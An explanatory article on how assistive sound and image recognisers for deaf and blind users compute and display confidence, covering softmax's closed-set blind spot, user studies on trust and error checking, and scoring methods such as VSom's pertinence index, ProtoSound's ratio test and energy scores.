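# Showing Classifier Confidence to Users of Assistive Recognition Systems

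## What assistive recognition systems do and why their errors are hard to notice

Assistive recognition systems are programs that name things for people who cannot see or hear them. For example, a blind person can photograph a can with a phone and hear a product name. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, gave four leading AI models a blurred photo of a can of Campbell's chicken corn chowder, taken by a blind or low-vision person. Sighted people can still recognise the can, but none of the models identified it fully and accurately. The team also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, recalled that the AI had identified canned pears as canned peaches.

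Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, a free phone app, reads text, describes photos and identifies products. Other systems recognize sounds for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. According to Pixel Magazine's *Como pôr o Apple Watch a ouvir a campainha e outros sons* (2026), the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 can alert the wearer to any of fifteen sounds, including a smoke alarm, a doorbell, breaking glass and a crying baby.

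A confidence display is anything an assistive recognition system adds to show users how far to trust a label, such as a percentage, a level from 0 to 5, a spoken "probably", or a refusal to answer. Most products for blind people lack one. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues*, a December 2026 article on Bioengineer.org, describes a review in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters* which found that the major commercial visual aids give no reliability cue for individual outputs.

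### From input to label

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a sound or photo, to one of a set of labels, called its known classes. Developers train it on examples that are already correctly labeled. The Apple Watch's known classes include "doorbell" but not "bicycle bell".

ProtoSound is a sound recogniser for deaf and hard-of-hearing users (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). The user first records about five samples of each sound they care about. The program turns each second of audio into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A neural network converts the spectrogram into a list of numbers, which works like the coordinates of a point on a map. The program averages the points for each sound to get a prototype, the typical location of that sound. When a new sound arrives, the program finds its point in the same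 way and picks the label of the nearest prototype.

Many other classifiers compute one raw score per known class. A standard last step raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 100%. The program announces the class with the largest share. For example, a hypothetical watch has three known classes: smoke alarm, doorbell and barking dog. A lorry reverses outside with a loud beep, and the raw scores are 2.5, 1 and 0. The shares are then 77%, 17% and 6%, so the watch reports a smoke alarm.

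The three shares add up to 100%, which leaves no share for any other sound. They depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so they would be the same if all three scores were ten points lower, even though lower scores might suggest a poor match with every class. Researchers call this closed-set recognition, meaning that the method assumes every input belongs to a known class. *SmoothOperator* (2026) writes the output of such a model as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of label y given the input x and given that y is in C, the set of known classes. The 77% is therefore the chance of a smoke alarm if the sound belongs to one of the three known classes, but the lorry belongs to none of them.

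The problem also occurs in working systems. *Mobile Sound Recognition for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing* (Fanzeres, Vivacqua and Biscainho, 2018) describes an Android app called VSom and notes that it also classified sounds from outside the user's collection, with results that "can be quite inconsistent". A watch that listens all day cannot announce a label every second, so it needs a rule for when to stay silent. Staying silent below a minimum score will filter out a faint hum, but not the lorry at 77%.

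Open-set recognition drops the assumption. In the definition of Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, the developers' knowledge of the world is incomplete at training time, and the classifier has to label the classes it has seen accurately while also dealing with ones it has not. The usual way is to compute a separate number for whether the input is familiar at all. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives the rule in its simplest form, for a model with six known classes of small photos. Let s(x) be a score that grows as the input x looks less familiar, and let τ be a cut-off:

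- if s(x) ≤ τ, give the known class with the highest score;
- if s(x) > τ, answer "unknown".

Vision-language models, the kind Garg and colleagues tested, fit this scheme only loosely because they write a sentence about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. They can still name the wrong product in a fluent sentence. Survey respondents reported some captions that were completely made up, but more often the captions were accurate and left out something critical, such as the brand or the ingredients.

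### Where unpredictable inputs come from

An unfamiliar input belongs to no known class or differs markedly from the training examples of its class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that is given a picture of a fox. The fox looks somewhat like a dog, so "dog" is an understandable mistake. In a deaf person's home, an unfamiliar input might be the beep of a new appliance that isn't on their phone's list of recognized sounds.

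A classifier can also fail on a known thing in an unusual form. If the training photos show dogs sitting on grass, it may not recognise a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Sounds vary too. Jain and colleagues point out that water running into a steel sink does not sound like water running into a porcelain one. Doorbells differ by make, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to record one's own doorbell, alarm or appliance if the phone does not recognise it automatically.

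In the technical literature, the fox is a semantic shift and the raincoat is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent, so one input can show both. The distinction matters for a confidence display because the system should decline to choose between dog and cat when it sees the fox, but should ideally still answer "dog" despite the raincoat. A deaf user would miss visitors if the system stayed silent at every unusual doorbell, so Tamang and colleagues argue that a model must be able both to generalise and to reject.

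Another problem is poor capture, where the object or sound may be ordinary but the photo or recording is bad. Blur, awkward framing and rotation are the common faults in photos taken by blind people. For sound, Google advises users of its Android alerts, on its *Sound Notifications* page, to check that no pillow or book is blocking the phone and to keep the television volume low. Poor capture could be classed as covariate shift, but it is a separate category here because users can often do something about it, such as turning a can or moving the phone, if they learn that something is wrong.

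Poorly taken photos can greatly reduce a recognition system's accuracy. Garg and colleagues assembled 1,859 product photos taken by blind people, all clear enough for the researchers to verify the product. The best model was right on 98% of the photos without quality problems, 75% of those with at least one problem, and 69% of those with several.

### Scores, thresholds and reliance

A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely a label is to be right, like the watch's 77% for a smoke alarm. But a program can produce a percentage that has little to do with how often it is right. Calibration is how closely the scores match the program's actual accuracy. If an app attaches 80% to a hundred product names, about eighty of them should be correct. If only sixty are, the app is overconfident. Calibration also depends on the inputs, so scores that match the app's accuracy on sharp test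 photos may be far off on photos that a blind person takes in a dim kitchen.

A fit score measures how closely an input resembles stored examples of the class the system assigned it to. VSom computes one from the distance between the new sound and the user's recordings of that class, and shows it as a level from 0 for an unrecognised sound to 5 for the closest match. Fanzeres and colleagues call it a confidence level, but it is not a probability, so a "4" beside "doorbell" does not mean that the label is right four times in five.

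A threshold is the score at which the system's behaviour changes. A watch might vibrate for a smoke alarm at 60% and stay silent at 59%. Abstention means declining to give a label. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) built a test app, URCam, that said "Don't know" when its confidence fell below 0.4 or was spread too evenly over many labels. Where designers set the threshold affects which errors users encounter. The watch's error is a false alarm if it reports a smoke alarm when none is sounding, a miss if it stays silent during a real one, and a misattribution if it reports the alarm as a kettle.

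These numbers are meant to support appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. For example, a user cooks with the can that the app named correctly and takes a second photo of the one it got wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong label, as when someone serves the peaches. Underreliance is rejecting a right one, as when someone ignores a real doorbell because the watch has been wrong before.

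### Checking an answer without the sense it depends on

A hearing person whose watch reports a smoke alarm can check by listening, but a deaf person at home alone may have no evidence other than the watch. The same difference appears in everyday tasks. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of blind people who ask AI tools for computer help, looked at instructions that refer to a nonexistent button. Sighted users can often dismiss such an instruction at a glance, but blind participants had to go through the interface item by item with a screen reader before they could conclude that the mistake was in the instruction and not in their own search.

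Blind users have found ways to catch some of these errors. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) lists some from earlier research, such as learning which mistakes a tool tends to make and checking for those, or noticing that a description does not fit the situation. Touch and weight also help. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because broth is more liquid. But Coca-Cola and Diet Coke come in the same kind of can, as pears and peaches may, so they are hard to tell apart this way. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) adds that some explanations AI systems offer are themselves visual, such as heatmaps laid over a picture, so a blind person cannot use them to check the result.

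Hong and Kacorri measured how well such checking works. Twelve blind and low-vision people used URCam at home to identify fifteen grocery products, twice each, and judged after every label whether it was right. The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught only about half of its errors, and they did no better in the second round than in the first. They felt certain or very certain in 90% of cases when they accepted a correct label and in 84% when they accepted a wrong one, so their certainty was almost no guide to whether the app had made a mistake. One participant said of another app, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." The study was small and covered a single session. Some participants also had enough remaining sight to help them, so people with no sight at all may well catch fewer errors.

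Help from a sighted person would resolve many of these cases, but people do not always have or want it. More than half of the respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey checked product captions with a sighted person rarely or less often. People noticed some errors only through their consequences. One respondent called the pharmacy because a course of medicine was taking far too long to finish.

Errors are also hard for deaf users to notice during testing. Jain and colleagues therefore measured ProtoSound's accuracy in real places with 19 hearing people, who could listen to the sounds and judge the labels. They describe this as a step before trials with deaf users. *How to use your device to detect sounds in iOS 14*, an older guide from the British charity AbilityNet, reports that the iPhone sometimes missed or misidentified sounds in the charity's tests. It recommends having a hearing person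 present to find out which alarms in the home the phone recognises.

A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how far a user should trust any one answer, because accuracy varies with the quality of the photo. The best model that Garg and colleagues tested was right on 98% of clear product photos and 75% of flawed ones. If half of a person's photos are flawed, the average is roughly 87%, and a user who relies on that figure will trust answers about clear photos too little and answers about flawed photos too much. A sighted person could correct for this by looking at the photo, but a blind person often cannot tell whether it is flawed.

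Published averages can also leave out the hardest inputs. The four methods that Fanzeres and colleagues compared for VSom scored between about 89% and 93% on 300 recordings, each from one of 30 known classes. The researchers note that such a test does not measure how the app performs in real situations, where unknown sounds occur.

General warnings have a similar weakness. Apple sensibly tells users not to rely on sound recognition in emergencies or wherever they could come to harm, since the feature sometimes fails. But this warning applies equally to every alert, so it doesn't help a deaf person woken at night by a "smoke alarm" alert decide whether to believe it.

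## Finding out what users need to know about reliability

For *Visualizing Non-Speech Sounds for the Deaf*, Matthews, Fong and Mankoff (2005) interviewed eight people about how a screen could keep them aware of the sounds around them. Two were profoundly deaf, two mostly deaf and four hard of hearing. The researchers showed them ten sketches of displays, some for a handheld organiser and others for a computer screen or a wall. The sketches used icons, maps, rings or spectrograms to show what a sound was, where it came from or how loud it was. The participants had four requirements: to know what had made a sound, to look back over earlier sounds, to choose which sounds appeared, and to know how confident the system was in its identification.

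One participant's worry shows why confidence is on the list. Fanzeres and colleagues report that this person feared the display would show "voices" at home: "If no one was there I would wonder 'what is going on?'" For a deaf person alone in the house, the word could mean an intruder, a television left on or a mistake by the recogniser.

Other participants described sounds they had missed. One had left a vacuum cleaner running all night. A deaf couple had burned food and did not know their fire alarm was going off until a hearing friend visited. So people had good reason to want a recogniser even if it sometimes showed voices that weren't there.

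The team then built two prototypes that marked each identification as "High", "Medium" or "Low" confidence and made the icon more or less opaque to match. Four people evaluated them, and the confidence marks were important for their trust in the system. But the recogniser, which the team had trained for an office, identified ringing phones and speech correctly every time. The participants therefore had little chance to find out whether a "Low" mark would help them catch a mistake.

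### Wanting confidence, and not wanting percentages

Yeung, Alonzo and Huenerfauth (2020), in *Interest and Requirements for Sound-Awareness Technologies Among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Users*, asked 38 people a similar question in an online survey. All of them regularly wore hearing aids or cochlear implants, yet most reported missing an important sound at home at least once a day. They rated on a six-point scale how much they would care about various facts once an app had detected a sound. Most wanted to know where the sound came from, how urgent it was and how certain the app was about it. Yeung and colleagues note that this agrees with Bragg, Huynh and Ladner (2016), who surveyed 87 people for *A Personalizable Mobile Sound Detector App Design for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Users*. The 38 respondents were mostly young, with an average age of about 25, and they were rating an imagined app,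 so they could ask for more information without having to read it.

People were less keen when they saw what a confidence display might look like. Dhruv Jain, who later led the work on ProtoSound, ran two studies on sound in the home. For *Exploring Sound Awareness in the Home*, Jain, Lin and colleagues (2019) first interviewed 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The interviewees split evenly on whether a system should show its confidence. One was curious how well the technology worked and how to improve it. Another saw no need for a confidence display, because she would only use the technology if it was accurate.

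The team then simulated a recogniser for ten people, six of whom had also taken part in the interviews. The sessions took place in a university lounge with a kitchen, a dining area and a bathroom. An actor started the microwave, washed dishes and knocked at the door. A researcher sitting behind the participant chose the labels that appeared on a tablet. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets people react to a system before anyone has built it.

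Participants also looked at three mock-ups for sounds that the system could not identify with certainty. One gave only the location of the sound, another listed possible sounds with a percentage for each, and the third showed loudness as a waveform. Only four of the ten participants wanted to see the confidence level. Those who objected said that it could reduce trust in the system and that the figures were not meaningful. One participant said that someone who read "52% microwave beep or 23% something else" would still have to go and check.

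All ten, however, said they would use a system that showed only where a sound came from. Eight thought it could be useful to add a rough category, such as "an alarm-like sound", or a short list of candidates, such as a clock alarm or a microwave. These hints make a sound quicker to check than a percentage does, because a percentage doesn't tell users where to look. Someone who knows that an alarm-like sound came from the kitchen can walk there and look at the microwave.

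The two sets of answers may conflict less than they appear to. The survey asked whether people cared how certain an app was, while the mock-up study tested whether people liked one way of showing that certainty. Someone could want a warning about uncertain identifications but not find "52%" useful. This is only a plausible reading, because neither study compared words with percentages on the same people.

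### Which errors people will put up with

Jain and colleagues also asked the ten participants about three kinds of error. Misattribution was the worst, and seven said it would undermine their trust. One likely reason is that a misattribution combines the other two errors. If a watch reports a smoke alarm as a doorbell, the wearer goes to the door when nobody rang and misses the alarm.

Seven participants would accept misses as long as the sound had nothing to do with safety. One of them had been at home for a week while a carbon monoxide alarm beeped, until a neighbour mentioned it. This participant cared about sounds like that but did not mind missing unimportant ones, "because I've lived all my life like that."

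Most participants found false alarms annoying but tolerable. Their patience had limits, and one described what would happen if the system kept reporting a sound from the same place: "I keep on checking checking checking". *Not There Yet*, a study of mobile sound recognition for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, warns that users who get frequent errors may learn to ignore notifications and then miss a fire alarm or an approaching vehicle.

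Three participants pointed out that a correct label can still mislead. If the display shows "smash" when the sound came from a film on television, the user might get up to look for broken glass. No confidence score would solve this problem, because the recogniser could justifiably give "smash" a score of 95%, and the user needs to know the source of the sound.

The setting also affects which errors blind people find acceptable. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2017) of how blind people react to errors while navigating indoors. They accepted errors that carried little risk, but not those that could expose them to social stigma, such as the wrong gender on a bathroom sign. To guard against these, they would ask a sighted person or use their mobility skills. A designer who ranked errors only by physical danger would rank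 the bathroom error far too low.

### How blind people check and challenge answers

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people about their use of visual assistance apps. All but one were totally blind, and all used such apps at least weekly. Before the interview, the researchers asked each person for three real-life examples, covering answers they trusted, distrusted and were unsure about. Much of the study therefore concerns things people had already done, which makes it more useful than one that only asks people what they want.

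Participants learned what an app could do by trying it on things they already knew. One tried Be My AI, which uses an OpenAI model to describe photos, in a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar did not sell. Several people kept to tasks where they would easily notice a mistake and avoided tasks where errors were likely and hard to detect, such as checking clothes for stains.

Participants could catch many errors without deliberately checking. Text recognition often turns "m" into "rn", so web addresses come out ending in "dot corn", and one participant corrected these without thinking. Another had never heard of "Heetos" and concluded that the packet said Cheetos. But context only helps users catch answers that sound wrong. One app read the date 10/01 on some paperwork as a deadline of October 1st, when it meant January 10th. Both dates were plausible, and a score for character recognition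 might have been high, because the app had read the characters correctly.

When context was not enough, people used their other senses. They shook cans to tell beans from corn. An app described one participant's package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the participant knew from the feel of the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Another rejected the description "light blue" for a shirt because the material felt like the lavender one.

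People also compared apps with each other or with an ordinary scanner. Agreement reassured them, but disagreement often left them unsure which result was right. One participant got conflicting descriptions of the same room from two apps, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat. A participant who had asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone could check the answer more decisively, by dialling the number to see whether the phone on the desk rang. The call reached the school counsellor instead, so the number was wrong.

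Participants asked sighted people as a last resort for some questions and for convenience for others. When accuracy or security mattered, they sought out a trusted friend or relative. For small things, they asked whoever was nearby. One person asked the driver on the way to university what colour their shirt was, because an app's answer had seemed doubtful. According to earlier research that Alharbi and colleagues cite, deaf people similarly confirm doubtful sound alerts with hearing people they trust.

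Participants also wanted to challenge and correct answers, as they were used to doing with sighted helpers. If a helper says that something is blue, a blind person can ask whether it is dark blue or light blue. Seeing AI offered no such exchange after a description. Be My AI did have a chat, with mixed results. When the participant with the office phone typed that the number was wrong, it replied with an apology. It described another participant's white cane as a "hiking pole" in a photo of a nature trail, and did not change its answer when asked directly whether it was a white cane. Users can't check an answer through a chat that always accepts corrections or always rejects them, because its replies don't depend on what is in the photo.

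Participants here also disagreed about confidence ratings. One would have liked to see "10% rattlesnake" when an app labelled their cat a rattlesnake. Another would use a confidence figure for scanned documents to decide whether to find someone to read them. A third preferred words such as "uncertain" or "possible", placed at the doubtful part of the document. Marking the doubtful part would be more useful than scoring the whole page, because a scanned letter can be almost entirely right but have one wrong digit in the amount due.

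Others were unconvinced. One, who was too busy to study explanations, said, "Either it's working or it's not working". Another doubted that confidence scores could mean anything, because an app has no original document to compare its reading with. The app does lack an original for any single scan, but developers can check the calibration of its scores on documents whose text they know.

Participants agreed more about the camera. They wanted to hear about a bad photo while they were still taking it. Seeing AI already announced which edges of a document were visible, but participants had to work out which way to move the phone, and how far. They wanted instructions such as "rotate right" for a bottle.

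### From stated wishes to decisions

These studies are small. The two by Jain and colleagues involved 16 people in total, six of whom took part in both, and most participants in the second lived alone. The 26 blind interviewees were all recruited through the National Federation of the Blind, a US organisation, and were frequent users of the technology. People who had tried an app once and given up would probably have had other complaints. A designer can learn from figures such as "four of ten" that opinions differ, but not what share of deaf people would switch a confidence display off.

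Even in a larger sample, people may not know which display would help them. Hong and Kacorri's participants felt certain of most of the wrong labels they accepted, so they would have had little reason to ask for help with them. Earlier research has also found that blind people can trust wrong image captions too much. Users could prefer a display that increases this misplaced trust to a tiresome one that would make them safer. Interviews cannot settle whether a display makes users safer. Researchers need to have people use it and count the errors they catch. Projects such as HomeSound and SoundWatch have since given deaf users working recognisers to try.

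How people already handle answers they doubt is better evidence of what they need to know than their stated preferences. The accounts above include five decisions that a display must support.

| Decision | Example | What the user needs from the display |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the answer | Cook with the can the app named | Grounds to believe that the label is right often enough for this purpose |
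| Ignore it | Dismiss "rattlesnake" as a label for the cat | A sign that the label is a weak guess |
| Check by touch or context | Shake a can, or walk to the kitchen to look at the microwave | Something to check, such as a location or the other likely labels |
| Try again | Turn a bottle and take another photo | Whether the photo or recording is at fault, and how to improve it |
| Ask a person | Have someone read the letter aloud | Early notice that the app is unlikely to succeed |

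A single percentage mainly helps users decide whether to act on a result or ignore it. It does little to help them choose among the other three options, because the right choice depends on why the score is low. Suppose an app is 40% confident about a product. If the photo is blurred and the product is common, the user should take another photo. If the photo is sharp and the product is not among the classes the app can recognise, more photos will only waste time. In the study by Alharbi and colleagues, one participant at a small Mexican grocery spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product. Seeing AI then reported that it could not recognise the product and suggested trying again.

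### A medicine bottle and a bird

How much confidence a user needs depends on the harm an error would do and on the cost of checking. Let *p* be the chance that the label is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong label, and *c* the cost of a check that settles the matter. Acting without a check costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and checking costs *c*. It is therefore worth checking when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or equally when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

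Nobody does this calculation in practice, but it shows why the same score can call for different actions. It also assumes that *p* is accurate, so it would be worthless when a watch reports a reversing lorry as a smoke alarm at 77%.

Suppose a blind person photographs a medicine bottle, the app names the right tablets with 95% confidence, and taking the wrong tablets would be a thousand times as bad as the trouble of asking someone. Checking is then worthwhile at any confidence below 99.9%, so it makes no difference whether the app shows 95% or 99%. The user needs to know whether the app read the drug name and dose in full and, if it didn't, which way to turn the bottle. One interviewee had this trouble with a prescription bottle whose text ran around the curve and out of the picture. The user then needs a quick way to reach a person. If calling someone is slow, or means showing private medical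 details to a stranger, the trouble of checking, *c*, goes up and people will be tempted to skip it, even though the wrong tablets are no less dangerous.

Another example is a deaf person whose tablet shows "bird chirp". This label delighted one participant in the simulated home, who could hear birds only when he was alone in a forest with his hearing aids turned all the way up. If the sound was really a squeaky hinge, the only consequence is that he was pleased by mistake. To check, he would have to find a hearing person before the sound stopped, which is more trouble than the mistake. Because *c* is larger than *L*, checking is never worthwhile, whatever the score.

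If a system required as much confidence to label birdsong as to identify a medicine bottle, it would leave most birdsong unlabeled. The birdsong label can appear at modest confidence, perhaps as "possibly a bird", but it should not make a watch vibrate. Nine of the ten participants in that study wanted the system to filter the sounds it showed, after a scenario in which they tried to work on a laptop while labels for the television, the air conditioning and a roommate's phone call kept appearing.

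## Computing a score that can reveal an unfamiliar input

The rule for when to check an answer needs an accurate *p*, the chance that the label is right. Most classifiers already produce a number that looks like one. Their last step, which turns raw scores into shares that add up to 100%, is the softmax function. With K known classes and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the share of class *i* is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

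where exp(z) means *e* raised to the power z. Many systems use the largest share as their confidence score.

### The blind spot of softmax

Suppose a sound recogniser has three known classes: doorbell, kettle and dog bark. A visitor presses the bell, and the raw scores are 2, 0 and 0. The doorbell's share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 0.79, so the user sees "doorbell, 79%". Later a drill starts next door, and the raw scores are −6, −8 and −8. The drill matches none of the classes well, but the user sees "doorbell, 79%" again, because lowering every raw score by 8 divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number and leaves the share unchanged.

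The drill's low raw scores were a sign that the input was unfamiliar, but the formula removed that sign. The network gives some other unfamiliar inputs high raw scores, so even the raw scores don't show that those inputs are unfamiliar.

Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Sensor-Based TinyML Acoustic Monitoring System for Edge-Side Animal Sound Recognition*, measured how confident a classifier can be about sounds it was never trained on. They built a small program to recognise six animals of the Qinghai–Tibet Plateau, including the snow leopard and the wild yak, with a seventh class for background noise. It labelled 98.3% of the test sounds correctly. They then recorded claps, typing, knocks, phone alerts and whistles, none of which were in the training data, and cut the recordings into 0.2-second windows.

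The program labelled 40% of these windows as one of the six animals. For 26% of all the windows, it gave an animal a softmax share of 0.90 or more. For phone alerts, that figure was 37%. A designer who hid every label below 90% would still have shown an animal for about a quarter of the windows. The test used only 15 clips, so other recordings could give quite different percentages. Even so, the program was often very confident that a phone alert was an animal, despite its excellent accuracy on the classes it knew.

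The background class helped. The classifier assigned 60% of the unfamiliar windows to it, including nearly all of the typing but only about a third of the clapping. Wang and Yu had trained the class on sounds such as wind, rain, distant speech and machinery. A background class can catch new sounds that resemble its training examples, but there is no reason to expect it to catch others.

*An Open-Set Recognition and Few-Shot Learning Dataset for Audio Event Classification* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Perez-Castanos and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to test whether a classifier can reject unfamiliar sounds in the home. The dataset has 24 kinds of alarm and doorbell, which a system should recognise, and ten kinds of unwanted sound, such as coughs, music, footsteps and clattering pans. In one arrangement, the classifier trains on five of the unwanted kinds, and the other five appear only in the test.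 Researchers can then measure how well it rejects new kinds of unwanted sound separately from how well it rejects those it trained on.

Their baseline classifiers also avoid softmax. Each known class gets its own yes-or-no score, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the raw score, and these scores don't have to sum to 1. If none is above 0.5, the system treats the sound as unwanted. With the raw scores from the example, the doorbell class gets 0.88 when the bell rings and 0.002 during the drilling. The system no longer mistakes the drill for a doorbell, but it would still make that mistake with an unfamiliar sound that had a high raw score.

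### VSom's group pertinence index

A recogniser can also compare the new sound directly with stored examples. VSom, the Android app whose 0-to-5 level is a fit score, does this after it has picked a label. The app describes each sound with 54 numbers, the averages and standard deviations of measurements such as how quickly the spectrum changes. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats these numbers as independent evidence, uses them to choose the label. Fanzeres and colleagues preferred this classifier to slightly more accurate ones because a phone could retrain it quickly whenever the user added a sound.

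The app then computes what the researchers call the group pertinence index:

g = d(a, c) − d(p\*, c)

Here *a* is the point for the new sound, *c* is the centre (the average) of the user's recordings of the chosen class, and *p\** is whichever of those recordings lies closest to *a*. The letter *d* stands for straight-line distance. The index is negative if the new sound lies closer to the centre than its nearest recording does, and positive if it lies farther out. The app converts it into a level:

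| Level shown | Group pertinence index |
|---|---|
| 5 | below 0 |
| 4 | 0 to just under 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to just under 1 |
| 2 | 1 to just under 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 to just under 2 |
| 0 (unrecognised) | 2 or more |

The calculation uses recordings from only one class, so it adds little computation to recognition. Recognising a sound took 3.6 seconds in total on the researchers' test phone, which had a 1 GHz processor.

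Fanzeres and colleagues chose the thresholds from their 300 recordings, where values above 1 occurred mostly when the label was wrong. Because these were all known sounds, the thresholds reflect how the app confuses one known sound with another, such as a shower with a tap, and a completely new sound may behave differently. The researchers also note that each class should have its own intervals for finer results.

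To see what the index measures, suppose each sound has two features instead of 54, and the user has stored four doorbell recordings, at (−4, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). Their centre is (0, 0).

A new sound is at (5.2, 0), which is 5.2 from the centre. Its nearest recording, at (4, 0), is 4 from the centre. The index is 5.2 − 4 = 1.2, so the app shows level 2.

Another sound arrives at (0, 1.9), which is 1.9 from the centre. Its nearest recordings, at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), are both 2 from the centre. The index is 1.9 − 2 = −0.1, so the app shows level 5, the highest. But this sound is 2.76 from its nearest recordings, more than twice as far as the sound that got level 2 was from its own.

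The index gives this result because it compares two distances from the centre and ignores direction. A sound can lie close to the centre but well away from every recording, for instance above the line on which they all lie. The centre itself gets an index of −2, though no recording is within 2 units of it. The centre can be this far from the recordings when a user stores two different bells, front door and back door, under the one label "doorbell". It then lies between the two bells, and any unfamiliar sound that falls there will get the top level if the classifier has labelled it a doorbell.

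A sound that exactly matches a stored recording gets only level 4. It is as far from the centre as the recording is, so its index is 0, and level 5 requires a negative index.

A low level is more informative than a high one. Geometrically, the index can never be larger than the distance from the new sound to its nearest recording, so level 0 guarantees that the sound is at least 2 units from everything the user has stored for that class. A sound at level 5 may still be far from all of those recordings.

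The meaning of "2 units" depends on how the features are scaled. The formula adds the squared differences across all 54 features with equal weight. If one feature were a pitch in hertz, with values in the thousands, and another were a ratio between 0 and 1, the pitch would determine almost the whole distance. If a programmer recorded the example's vertical feature in units a tenth the size, 1.9 would become 19. The sound would be the same, but its index would jump from −0.1 to 17 and its level would drop from 5 to 0.

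The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and Yu do this for all 312 features, and copy the averages and standard deviations onto the device so that it scales live sound in the same way. Standardising would change the values of VSom's index, so its thresholds would have to be set again.

Fanzeres and colleagues also tried the app with four deaf people, aged 21 to 28, in a session of about an hour. The participants recorded sounds they could make themselves, such as knocking on tables and whistling, and had the app recognise them. Three said it had helped them at least once to perceive what was happening around them. But the participants used an early version, and the researchers did not compare the app with and without its confidence level, so the test can't show whether the level helped anyone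 spot a wrong label.

### ProtoSound's ratio test

ProtoSound, the recogniser that users train with about five samples of each sound, compares a new sound with two classes instead of one. It finds the distance to the nearest prototype, d₁, and the distance to the second-nearest, d₂, and divides them:

R = d₁ / d₂

If R is 0.6 or less, ProtoSound gives the label of the nearest prototype. Otherwise it ignores the sound. Jain and colleagues adapted this test from earlier work by Júnior and colleagues and chose 0.6 after internal experiments. ProtoSound also ignores anything quieter than 45 decibels, about the level of an air conditioner's hum, unless the user changes the setting.

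Suppose a sound is at a distance of 3 from the doorbell's prototype and 4 from the microwave's. The ratio is 0.75, so the program reports nothing, even though the sound is close to both. Another sound is at a distance of 30 from the doorbell's prototype and 60 from the microwave's. The ratio is 0.5, so the program reports a doorbell, even though this sound is ten times as far from the doorbell's prototype as the first sound.

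The ratio mainly measures ambiguity, meaning how clearly one known class beats the next. Like softmax, it compares known classes with each other and can miss that none of them fits. But unlike softmax, it always rejects a sound extremely far from every prototype, because the distances to all the prototypes are then nearly equal. If D is the distance between the two nearest prototypes, then d₂ can't be more than d₁ + D. A sound that passes the test must therefore satisfy d₁ ≤ 0.6 × (d₁ + D), which simplifies to d₁ ≤ 1.5 × D.

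How much protection this gives depends on which sounds the user has recorded. If the doorbell and the microwave are 60 apart, a sound up to 90 from the doorbell can pass if it lies directly away from the microwave. If they are 5 apart, the limit is 7.5. So a user with a few very different sounds will get more false alarms from unfamiliar ones, and a user with several similar beeps will get more misses. Multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so 0.6 does not depend on units in the way that VSom's thresholds do, but scaling one feature differently from the others still changes the result.

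There is little direct evidence of how well the test rejects unfamiliar sounds. In Jain and colleagues' main laboratory experiment, every test sound belonged to one of the five classes the program had just learned. In the field study, ProtoSound's labels were right 87.4% of the time on average, but participants rated only the sounds it reported. Fourteen of the 19 gave examples of sounds it had sometimes missed, and two participants named sounds it frequently missed, jingling keys and birdsong. The ratio test may have suppressed some of these sounds, and others may have been too quiet.

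Research on synthetic speech supports comparing the best match with its rivals. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) describes a system that uses prototypes to identify which speech generator produced a recording. Recordings from unknown generators tended to match several known ones weakly, and the margin between matches was a better sign of this than raw similarity. Using a threshold set beforehand on separate data, the system rejected 69% of the recordings from unknown generators. It attributed the other 31% to a known generator, often one that works in a similar way. A home recognition system would have the same difficulty with a new oven whose beep resembles the old microwave's.

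### Energy, density and OpenMax

Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection, and most of the standard methods for it came from work on images. OpenMax, introduced by Bendale and Boult in 2016, was an early attempt to modify softmax to handle unfamiliar inputs. It records how far each class's training examples lie from the class average and fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest of these distances. When a new input is unusually far from a class, OpenMax moves part of that class's score to an extra class, "unknown". The final shares, including the one for "unknown", still add up to 100%.

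The largest softmax share became the standard baseline soon afterwards, and later methods mostly tried to beat it. One of these was the energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). It uses the same raw scores without turning them into shares:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

A lower energy indicates a more familiar input. In the earlier example, the real doorbell has an energy of −2.24 and the drill has 5.76, so the two are easy to tell apart. The maximum logit is a simpler, related measure. It is the largest raw score, which is 2 for the doorbell and −6 for the drill.

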